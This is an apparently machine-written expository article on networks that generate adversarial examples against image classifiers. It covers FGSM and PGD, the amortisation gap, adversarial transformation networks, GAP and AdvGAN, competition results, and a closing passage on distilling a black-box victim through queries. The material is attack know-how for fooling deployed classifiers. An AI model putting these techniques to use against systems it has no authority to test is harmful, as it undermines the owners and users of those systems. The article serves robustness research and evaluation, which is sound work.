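# Neural networks that learn to generate adversarial examples in one pass

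## Adversarial examples and what it means to learn an attack

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an image's pixel values to one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would see nothing odd about it. Attackers usually make one by adding a small, carefully chosen pattern, called a perturbation, to an ordinary image. Most attacks search for a new perturbation for each image. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks, called attack generators, to take a new image and output a perturbation or a whole adversarial image in a single forward pass.

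Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by altering the text of e-mails. The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that surprisingly small changes to an input can change how a deep network classifies it.

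### Budget, goal and access

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$, a classifier $f$ and a distance $\mathcal{D}$, an image $x'$ is adversarial if $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and $f$ labels $x'$ wrongly. Here $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Some papers also require that $f$ labelled the original $x$ correctly, and others count any change of label. This difference matters when comparing published success figures.

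Three distances are common. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for defended classifiers, uses $\epsilon = 8/255$ in one of its settings, which is eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The budget is a crude proxy for the condition that the true label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but add that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

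An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ beforehand and succeeds only if the classifier outputs $t$.

Attackers also differ in their access to the victim, the model they want to fool. In a white-box attack, they have its architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, they don't have the victim but build adversarial images on another model, a surrogate, hoping the images will also fool the victim. In a query attack, they have no relevant model and can only send images to the victim and see its outputs. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, consider query attacks harder than transfer attacks.

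### One search per image

Consider the white-box, untargeted case. Let $L(f(x),y)$ be a loss that is high when $f$ gives the true label a low probability; cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is the common choice. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

for the image at hand. Two gradient methods for this problem recur throughout the literature.

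*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step: $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x),y))$. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, assuming the loss is close to linear over so short a distance. A step with $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave to a photograph.

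Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient at each step and, if the step leaves the permitted region, moves the image back to the nearest point inside. It often starts from a random point in that region. PGD is the standard example of an iterative attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each image by repeated gradient steps.

The loss surface has many peaks, so PGD could stop on a low one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The end points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the best a gradient method can do,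 at least on those models.

### One training run for all images

An attack generator is usually an encoder-decoder network. The encoder's layers condense the image into a smaller set of features, and the decoder expands those features back to the size of the image. One of Baluja and Fischer's networks for 28×28 digit images has three convolutional layers, then layers that build up the output through 7×7 and 14×14 grids. This network outputs an adversarial image, while other designs output a perturbation to add to the original.

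Some attack generators are trained with a discriminator, a component borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator trains on the discriminator's output until the discriminator classifies the generated images as real. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) applies this set-up to attacks under the name AdvGAN. The discriminator is optional, as *NAG* (2017) describes a GAN-inspired design in which only the generator trains.

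With or without a discriminator, the attacker's problem has changed. In place of one $\delta$ per image, the attacker looks for one set of network weights $\theta$:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+g_\theta(x)),y)\big], \qquad \|g_\theta(x)\|\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every } x.$$

Here $g_\theta(x)$ is the perturbation that the generator outputs for $x$, and the expectation is an average over images. The attacker solves this problem once and then only evaluates $g_\theta$.

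*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) treats this as one case of a general technique. When many similar optimisation problems need solving, a model can learn to predict their solutions, which amortises the computation by spreading it over all the problems. The term comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics, but *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also uses "amortize" to describe replacing a separate optimisation for each input with a generator network. The hope is that adversarial perturbations have common structure, so that what the network learns on some images applies to others.

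A training step goes as follows. The generator outputs perturbations for a batch of images, and the program adds them and runs the results through the classifier, whose weights stay frozen. Backpropagation then carries the gradient of the loss back through the classifier to the perturbation, and from there into the generator:

$$\nabla_\theta\, L = \Big(\frac{\partial g_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big|_{\delta=g_\theta(x)}.$$

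The right-hand factor is the gradient that PGD would use to change the pixels of one image. The amortised attack uses it to update weights that all images share. Amos shows how close the two problems are by considering a degenerate model that ignores its input and outputs its own parameters, $g_\theta(x)=\theta$. Training this model on a single image is an ordinary gradient attack on that image, while training it on a collection of images produces a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for every image.

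Another way to train a generator is to run PGD on many images first, then teach the network to reproduce the resulting perturbations. Amos warns that learning from known solutions works poorly when a problem has many equally good ones, and attacks look like such a case. Mądry and colleagues found the peaks of the loss about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, so a network that tried to match several at once could produce an average that matches none of them. Training directly on the loss avoids this because the network only has to find one good perturbation.

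FGSM is fast but not amortised, because it needs a forward and a backward pass through the victim or a surrogate for every image it attacks. A trained generator needs neither model, and Baluja and Fischer point out that it can be faster even than FGSM if it is no larger than the classifier. However, a trained generator does not adapt when the classifier changes. If the owner retrains the classifier, an attacker with white-box access who uses FGSM gets the new gradient on the next image, whereas the old generator keeps producing perturbations fitted to the old weights. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it no longer evaluates the objective once trained, and "semi-amortized" if it still does. A generator trained together with a few gradient steps that refine its output would be semi-amortised.

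### The amortisation gap

A generator can at best equal the separate search, because whatever it outputs for an image is one of the perturbations that the search could have chosen. The shortfall is the amortisation gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]-\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+g_\theta(x)),y)\big].$$

For a particular trained generator, its average loss replaces the second term, which usually makes the gap larger because training rarely finds the best $\theta$.

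Two toy classifiers show when there is a gap and when there isn't. Both compute a score and output the label $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget and wants to push the score toward the wrong sign, so the loss is $-y$ times the score, where $y$ is the true label.

A linear classifier labels an image $x$ by the sign of its score, $w^\top x + b$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the most harmful perturbation is $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, where $y=\pm 1$ is the correct label. It shifts the score toward the wrong label by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if $w=(3,-2)$ and $b=0$, the image $x=(1,1)$ with label $+1$ has a score of 1. With $\epsilon=0.25$, the most harmful perturbation is $(-0.25, 0.25)$,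 which lowers the score to $2.25-2.5=-0.25$ and flips the predicted label.

The formula depends on the image only through its label $y$, so a generator that can work out $y$ needs just two stored patterns, one the negative of the other, and its amortisation gap is zero. This simple attack does a lot of damage in high dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and this perturbation with $\epsilon=0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that when $b=0$, a step of $2|w^\top x|/\|w\|_1$ per pixel exactly reverses the score. The denominator sums contributions from every pixel, so a tiny change to each of many pixels can be enough.

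Now let the score be $|x_1|-1$, where $x_1$ is the first pixel value and may be negative. Suppose the budget is 0.2 and two images with label $+1$ have $x_1=1.1$ and $x_1=-1.1$, so both score 0.1. To lower the scores as far as the budget allows, the attacker must subtract 0.2 from the positive value and add 0.2 to the negative one, which brings both scores to $-0.1$. A generator that uses only the label must shift both images the same way, so it cannot lower both scores. Any fixed shift $c$ within the budget gives scores of $0.1+c$ and $0.1-c$, for an average loss of $-0.1$, while a separate search for each image reaches $+0.1$. A generator that uses the sign of $x_1$ closes this gap of 0.2.

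*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that one fixed pattern per network changed the labels of more than 90% of validation images on two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and VGG-F, so an attack on a real network can often succeed without adapting to the image. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation of the input, and more of it along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The linear formula can only be approximate there, so a generator that adapts to each image could do better.

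The gap has two sources. One is that the network lacks the capacity to represent the map from images to their best perturbations, or has not been trained enough to learn it. The fixed shift above has this problem. Amos notes that fully amortised models tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a perturbation for a 224×224 colour image has 150,528.

The other source is poor generalisation. Suppose every training image in the $|x_1|-1$ problem had a positive $x_1$. A generator that always subtracts 0.2 would be perfect on the training set. But on a new image with $x_1=-1.1$, it would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.3, making the classifier more confident.

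Both sources are familiar from variational autoencoders, generative models in which one network, the encoder, predicts a probability distribution for every data point. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap by comparing the encoder's predictions with the result of optimising each point separately. In their basic model, the gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) on MNIST and 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures. A larger encoder cut these figures to 1.11 and 3.09. But *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) attributes a separate loss on test data to encoders that overfit their training set, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity. None of these papers is about attacks, so their numbers don't transfer, but an attack generator can also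 have too little flexibility or too much.

The gap for an attack is hard to measure because the best perturbation is usually intractable to compute outside toy cases. In practice, one can instead run a strong iterative attack on the same images and compare its average loss with the generator's. This tends to underestimate the gap, since the iterative attack may also miss the best perturbation. If the iterative attack is weak enough, the estimate will be negative.

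The strength of the attack used for comparison matters because plain PGD sometimes fails badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute these failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident. They combined two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds and ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower than the original paper had reported. On one of those models, measuring the generator's gap against plain PGD would have made the generator look better than it was.

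### Three ways to count success

One attack can reach a higher loss than another without succeeding on more images, because extra loss doesn't help an untargeted attacker once the predicted label has changed. Most papers therefore report how many images an attack succeeds on, though they count successes in different ways.

The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines the fooling rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes, $f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)$, whether or not the original prediction was right. Computing it therefore requires no true labels. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under a stated attack.

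In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An untargeted attack makes it mislabel 800 of those 900. It also changes the labels of 60 of the 100 images that were already misclassified, 20 of them to the correct label. The fooling rate is 86%, because 860 of the 1,000 labels changed. After the attack, 880 images have a wrong label, so the attack success rate is 88% and robust accuracy is 12%. Researchers who count only the images that the classifier originally got right would report a success rate of 800 in 900, about 89%. A careful attacker would have left the 100 misclassified images unchanged, since a perturbation of zero is always within the budget, and so reduced robust accuracy to 10%.

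The gap between fooling rate and success rate widens when the victim classifier is less accurate. An attack that changes nothing has a fooling rate of 0% on these images but a success rate of 10%. Targeted attacks need a similar precaution. Baluja and Fischer left out images that the classifier already assigned to the target class, because those would have counted as successes without any attack.

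Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. If a generator fails on an image, another attack may still succeed, so robust accuracy measured with one generator is only an upper limit on the model's true robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend running several different attacks and counting an image as safe only if none of them succeeds.

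## Networks that turn an image into an adversarial one

Baluja and Fischer described the adversarial transformation network (ATN), an attack generator, in 2017 and published a conference version, *Learning to Attack*, in 2018. An ATN takes an image $x$ and outputs a whole new image $x' = g_\theta(x)$. Baluja and Fischer concentrated on targeted white-box attacks and trained a separate ATN for each target class, so a full set for a digit classifier has ten networks.

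### The two losses

Training an ATN means minimising a sum of two losses over the training images:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\beta\, L_{\mathcal X}\big(g_\theta(x_i),\,x_i\big) + L_{\mathcal Y}\big(f(g_\theta(x_i)),\,f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The input loss $L_{\mathcal X}$ measures how far the new image is from the original. Ideally it would match human perception, but Baluja and Fischer used $L_2$ distance. The output loss $L_{\mathcal Y}$ measures how far the classifier's output on the new image is from the output the attacker wants. Without it, the network could minimise the sum by copying its input. A larger weight $\beta$ keeps the image closer to the original but makes the attack succeed less often. Gradients pass back through the frozen classifier and update only the ATN.

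The attacker has to decide what output to aim for. The obvious choice is a probability of 1 for the target class and 0 for everything else. Baluja and Fischer instead start from the classifier's output on the original image, $y=f(x)$, and move the target class $t$ to the top with a reranking function:

$$r_\alpha(y,t)=\mathrm{norm}(\tilde y),\qquad \tilde y_k=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\max(y) & \text{if } k=t\\ y_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

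Here $\alpha>1$ sets how much the target's score should exceed the others, and norm rescales the entries to sum to 1. The output loss is the $L_2$ distance between $f(x')$ and $r_\alpha(y,t)$.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the target is class 3 and $\alpha=1.5$. The largest probability is 0.6, so the third entry becomes $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. Dividing the entries $(0.6,0.3,0.9)$ by their sum, 1.8, gives the goal $(0.33, 0.17, 0.50)$. Class 3 now has the highest probability, and class 1 still ranks above class 2. The $L_2$ distance from the original output to this goal is 0.50, compared with 1.12 for the goal $(0,0,1)$. Baluja and Fischer expected that keeping the other classes in order would reduce the distortion of the image.

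The reranking function uses only the classifier's own outputs, so an attacker can train an ATN on unlabelled images. The function also limits how much confidence in the target class the ATN is trained to produce. If another class leads with probability $m$, the function sets the target's entry to $\alpha m$, and the remaining entries add up to at least $m$. After rescaling, the target's probability is at most $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 60% for $\alpha=1.5$.

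### Two forms of output

An ATN can take two forms. A perturbation ATN computes $g_\theta(x)=\tanh(x+G(x))$, where $G$ is the trainable part. If the initial weights are small, $G(x)$ starts small too, and the network can easily learn slight changes. An adversarial autoencoder must rebuild the whole image from its internal features because it has no direct path from input to output.

In both forms, a final tanh keeps every value between $-1$ and $1$, the valid pixel range in these experiments. In the perturbation form, the tanh alters the image even when $G(x)=0$. A white pixel with value 1 becomes $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$, a drop of about 30 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. $G$ can correct most pixels, but no finite output restores pure white or black exactly.

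### Results on digits

Baluja and Fischer used autoencoding ATNs with three architectures to attack an MNIST classifier that was 98.6% accurate. The table shows the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over the ten target digits.

| ATN architecture | $\beta=0.010$ | $\beta=0.005$ | $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected layers | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
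| Convolutions, then a fully connected layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutions, then deconvolutions | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Deconvolutions are layers that enlarge a grid of features. Reducing $\beta$ raised the success rate for every architecture but made the outputs look less like the original digits. At $\beta=0.010$, Baluja and Fischer found no image of a 0 that the ATN could turn into an adversarial example classified as a 1. As intended, the reranking kept the original class in second place in 92% to 98% of the successful attacks.

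Most of the altered digits kept their shape and their empty backgrounds. The typical change was a dark patch in a light stroke, without the scattered noise that many earlier attacks produced.

Some images of digits were much easier to attack than others. Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 images through all ten deconvolutional ATNs with $\beta=0.005$, and all ten succeeded on 283 of them. If failures were independent from one target to the next, an average success rate of 82.5% would give fewer than 180 such images, even if the digit's own class counted as an automatic success. They also chained the ten ATNs, feeding each one's output to the next. All ten then succeeded on 741 images, but most of the final images were too degraded for a person to recognise.

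### Results on ImageNet

The larger test used Inception ResNet v2, a classifier with a 19.9% error rate on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Baluja and Fischer trained 20 ATNs, one for each pairing of five form-and-architecture combinations with four target classes. They trained each ATN for 6,400 steps, about a tenth of one pass through the training set, with $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=0.01$. The success rates below come from 1,000 validation images.

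| Form and architecture | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perturbation, Base-Deconv | 3.4M | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation, Conv-FC | 233.7M | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Autoencoder, Base-Deconv | 3.4M | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Autoencoder, Resize-Conv | 3.8M | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Autoencoder, Conv-Deconv | 12.8M | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

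Baluja and Fischer trained Base-Deconv, which starts with layers copied from the victim, in both forms, so it gives the cleanest comparison. It averaged 88% as an autoencoder and 41% as a perturbation network. Much of the difference comes from the volcano target, but the autoencoder also did better on the other three targets. The failures on volcano are odd, since they had chosen $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the learning rate in short runs that used only that target. Baluja and Fischer trained one network per combination, so it's hard to tell a real weakness from an unlucky training run.

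The perturbation networks left most of each photograph intact and put large changes along its edges or in a corner. They also added nearly the same pattern to every image, so in effect they had learned a universal perturbation, although they received each image as input and could have adapted to it. For the soccer ball target, Conv-FC drew part of a ghostly ball in the lower left corner. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a pattern at the edge disturbs the ranking of the other classes less, which lowers the output loss.

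The autoencoders changed each photograph differently. One put a few orange dots on a dog's face, and the classifier labelled the dog a volcano. Another darkened the lines on the tarmac under a space shuttle, and the classifier labelled the picture a zebra. The changes clustered around edges and fine texture. An autoencoder reproduces those regions poorly even without an attack, so it can add an adversarial signal there with little increase in the input loss. The two deconvolutional architectures also tended to leave checkerboard patterns. Resize-Conv avoided these but produced overly smooth images.

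### Early evidence on transfer

To test transfer, Baluja and Fischer trained a generator against their main MNIST classifier and ran its images through four other classifiers. They then trained a new generator against three classifiers at once. The table gives targeted success rates, with an asterisk for each classifier used to train the generator.

| Training | Main | Alternate 0 | Alternate 1 | Alternate 2 | Alternate 3 |
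|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One classifier, $\beta=0.005$ | 82.5%* | 15.7% | 16.1% | 7.7% | 28.9% |
| Three classifiers, $\beta=0.005$ | 93.6%* | 34.7% | 88.1%* | 82.7%* | 64.1% |
| Three classifiers, $\beta=0.010$ | 89.9%* | 37.9% | 83.9%* | 78.7%* | 70.2% |

The first generator's attacks depended heavily on the classifier it was trained against. They succeeded 82.5% of the time against that classifier but only 15.7% of the time against Alternate 0, which has the same architecture and differs only in its random starting weights. This may be partly because the reranking function gives the target class only a narrow lead, which a small difference between two classifiers can undo.

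Training on three classifiers more than doubled success on both unseen ones. However, adding three output losses while keeping $\beta$ the same gives the input loss less relative weight, so the new generator may just have made larger changes. Its higher success rate on the main classifier fits that explanation. But doubling $\beta$ to 0.010 slightly improved transfer to both unseen classifiers, so larger changes probably don't explain the whole improvement.

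### From a penalty to a hard budget

The input loss is a soft penalty that discourages large changes during training but doesn't limit the change to any particular image, so a success rate at $\beta=0.01$ can't be compared directly with one at a fixed limit of $\epsilon=8/255$. An $L_2$ penalty also allows a few very large changes, such as the corner patterns on ImageNet, that a tight $L_\infty$ limit would rule out.

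Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, criticise ATNs for lacking a fixed bound. Their method, GAP, builds the budget into the generator. The network outputs a raw perturbation $u$, which the program multiplies by

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|u\|_p}\right)$$

before adding it to the image. If the perturbation is over budget, this shrinks it to exactly $\epsilon$, and otherwise leaves it alone. The formula works for both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. The program then clips the result to the range of valid pixel values, which can only bring it closer to the original image and so never breaks the budget.

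Other generators limit each pixel separately. Take a raw output of $(2,-0.5,1)$ for three pixels, measured in multiples of an $L_\infty$ budget. Four ways of enforcing the budget give different perturbations:

| Method | Perturbation, in multiples of $\epsilon$ | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by the norm | $(1,\,-0.25,\,0.5)$ | One extreme pixel shrinks the change to all the others |
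| Clipping each pixel | $(1,\,-0.5,\,1)$ | Pixels beyond the limit pass back no gradient |
| tanh | $(0.96,\,-0.46,\,0.76)$ | The gradient fades as a pixel nears the limit |
| Sign | $(1,\,-1,\,1)$ | The gradient is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined |

Scaling is the only one of these that preserves the direction of the raw perturbation. But if the raw perturbation is far larger at one pixel than at the rest, the other pixels change by much less than the budget allows.

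Clipping doesn't have this problem. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) deliberately clips its generator's output to $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$ instead of using tanh. However, the optimiser gets no gradient from a pixel already past the limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a similar problem in attacks on single images, where clipping to the valid pixel range can leave the optimiser stuck on a flat spot. This should matter less for a generator, because gradients from other pixels and images still update their shared weights.

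Scaling a tanh output by $\epsilon$ keeps the change to each pixel below the budget $\epsilon$. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) uses $\delta=\epsilon\tanh(G(x))$, and *NAG* ends its generator in the same way. Bringing a pixel's change close to $\epsilon$ takes a large raw output. At a raw output of 2, the slope of tanh is only 0.07, so training adjusts that pixel slowly.

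A generator with a sign output would change every pixel by the full allowed amount, as FGSM does. Ordinary backpropagation couldn't train such a generator, so the attacker would need a substitute gradient. Changing all pixels by the same amount also distorts the direction of the perturbation. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) replaced the sign step in an iterative targeted attack on several models. Success against a held-out, adversarially trained model rose from 3.6% to 15.4% with one replacement and to 22.1% with another. A generator might not gain as much, but the result is evidence that using the sign can weaken an attack.

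A second constraint is that pixel values must stay within the valid range. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) criticises attacks that optimise an image first and clip it to this range only at the end, because the classifier may respond differently to the clipped version. GAP clips during training, before the image enters the classifier, so its generator trains on the images that the victim classifier will receive.

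The iterative attack in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) avoids clipping by using a tanh curve to map any number into the permitted range of change. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, that range runs from $-\min(x,\epsilon)$ to $\min(1-x,\epsilon)$, so a pixel at 0.98 with $\epsilon=0.05$ can fall by 0.05 but rise by only 0.02. A generator could use the same mapping as its last layer.

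The perturbation budget used in training can differ from the one used in the attack. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), a later variant of AdvGAN, clips perturbations during training to a budget tuned separately to improve transfer, while the test budget stays fixed.

### How GAP trains and how well it works

With the size of the perturbation fixed by construction, GAP needs no input loss. It trains on what Poursaeed and colleagues call a fooling loss. Let $H(c)$ be the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the perturbed image and class $c$, which equals $-\log p_c$ for a predicted probability $p_c$. For an untargeted attack on an image with true label $y$, GAP minimises

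$$-\log H(y).$$

An alternative is to minimise $\log H(c)$, where $c$ is the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image. The two losses gave similar results. A targeted attack minimises $\log H(t)$ for the chosen class $t$. A loss computed from the raw class scores worked best for the Inception classifier.

The outer logarithm changes which images most affect training. Without it, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.10 for an image that the classifier still labels correctly with 90% confidence and 0.99 for one whose true class has dropped to 1% probability. Training would therefore concentrate on images that already fool the classifier. The logarithm divides the gradient by $H(y)$, which changes these sizes to 0.95 and 0.21. In a targeted attack, the logarithm instead favours images that have nearly reached the target, which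 seems less useful.

Poursaeed and colleagues tried two generator architectures, a U-Net and a ResNet generator. The U-Net is an encoder-decoder with skip connections, which pass features from the encoder straight to the decoder. The ResNet generator shrinks the image, passes it through residual blocks, and enlarges it again. Each block adds a correction to its input. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments, and a version with six blocks produced the untargeted results below. Each cell gives the fooling rate on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, followed by the classifier's remaining accuracy. Budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

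| Victim | $\epsilon=7$ | $\epsilon=10$ | $\epsilon=13$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% / 30.0% | 80.8% / 17.7% | 88.5% / 10.6% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% / 28.8% | 84.1% / 14.6% | 90.7% / 8.6% |
| Inception v3 | 85.3% / 13.7% | 98.3% / 1.7% | 99.5% / 0.5% |

Targeted attacks on Inception v3 with $\epsilon=10$ succeeded 89.1% of the time on average over ten randomly chosen classes. The perturbations combined features of the target class with features of the input image. Among the examples that Poursaeed and colleagues illustrate, success ranged from 87.4% for hamster to 98.1% for jigsaw puzzle.

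At $\epsilon=10$, GAP's universal version fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images with one fixed pattern, while the generator that adapts to each image fooled it on 80.8%. The adaptive generator could in principle output the fixed pattern every time, so training must have missed a better solution. Part of its amortisation gap therefore comes from training, and a richer architecture alone might not close it.

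### ATNs in competition

Competitions with strict time limits suit attack generators, because nearly all the computation happens beforehand. The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 had a track for untargeted transfer attacks on unknown defences. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps and had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018, *CAAD 2018*). An ATN had come fourth in the untargeted track of the similar NIPS 2017 competition.

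In another report titled *CAAD 2018*, Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) describe an ATN variant that they say placed second. The organiser, GeekPwn (2018), lists the second-placed team as Labmem2018, but the report credits second place to a submission by "Hooin Zira", so the claim that this variant placed second depends on their report.

Since the rules fixed an $L_\infty$ budget, Dong and colleagues dropped the input loss and designed an output loss for untargeted attacks. While the classifier still gives the original label, the loss is the probability of its first choice minus that of its second. Once the label changes, the sign of the loss flips. Training therefore shrinks the original label's lead and then widens the wrong label's lead. For attacks on several classifiers at once, they kept the loss from falling below $-0.9$ so that training would not keep optimizing against a classifier already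 fooled by a wide margin. Reranking trains an ATN to produce a much smaller lead.

During training, they also added random noise to each adversarial image before passing it to the classifier. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and $\epsilon=16$, the generator had a fooling rate of 97% on the surrogate and averaged 90% on seven other models. An iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reached 99% on the surrogate but averaged only 31% on the others. The noise helped most against two models trained on adversarial examples, raising the generator's fooling rate from 58% to 83% on one and from 47% to 80% on the other.

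The generator did poorly when limited to changes of 2 to 6 brightness steps, even on the surrogate. Enlarging, shrinking and restoring the images before classification cut its fooling rate on one unseen model from 93% to 34%, though the momentum attack did even worse, at 25%.

The winning entry, by Sharma and colleagues, also used an ATN. They took a network trained with $\epsilon=16$ and doubled its perturbations to use the full budget of 32. In their tests, it succeeded on 98% to 100% of images against six of seven classifiers and defences, including the two best defences from 2017. The momentum attack succeeded on 70% and 72% of images against those two defences, but the time limit allowed it only seven steps. Sharma and colleagues had no trained ATN available for the targeted track and won it with an iterative attack.

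Their ATN added jigsaw-like patterns, and classifiers labelled most of its images "jigsaw puzzle" whatever they showed. This flaw was already visible in the 2017 entry. Sharma and colleagues used it in their own defence, which took the classifier's second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle". This raised accuracy against the ATN from 23.8% to 42.0%, with no loss on clean images.

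## Attackers trained with a discriminator

ATNs and GAP keep an adversarial image close to the original by penalising or limiting the distance between them. AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a GAN's discriminator to make perturbed images look natural to people. Hu and Tan's earlier system, MalGAN, used a GAN to disguise malware.

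### AdvGAN's three losses

The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The sum $x+G(x)$ then goes to two other networks, a frozen classifier $f$ and the discriminator $D$. The generator trains on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}.$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the classifier is from choosing the target class $t$. In the experiments, it was the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, or zero if that difference was negative. Once the target class has the highest score, this loss provides no gradient, and only the other two losses affect how the generator changes that image.

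The second loss comes from the discriminator, which outputs the probability that an image is real:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big).$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If $D$ outputs 0.9 for real images and 0.2 for adversarial ones, the value is $-0.33$. If $D$ can't distinguish them and outputs 0.5 for both, the value falls to $-1.39$. In practice, Xiao and colleagues used a version with squared errors, which makes training more stable.

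The discriminator looks at one image at a time, so it can't check whether an adversarial image resembles its own original. The third loss does this by penalising large perturbations:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The hinge loss is zero until a perturbation's $L_2$ norm exceeds $c$. With $c=3$, perturbations with norms of 2 and 5 give losses of 0 and 2. The ATN's input loss penalises even the smallest change. Because the hinge loss discourages large perturbations but doesn't prevent them, the experiments also capped the $L_\infty$ norm at 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and at 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10.

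Xiao and colleagues call an attack that needs the classifier only during training "semi-whitebox". ATNs and GAP generators work in the same setting.

### Distilling a victim through queries

If the attacker can't compute the victim's gradients, AdvGAN trains against a local copy. The attacker makes this copy by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. Static distillation finishes the copy before the generator's training begins:

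1. The attacker collects images that were not in the victim's training data.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim $b$ and records its outputs $b(x)$.
3. A local model $f$ trains to minimise the cross-entropy between $f(x)$ and $b(x)$.
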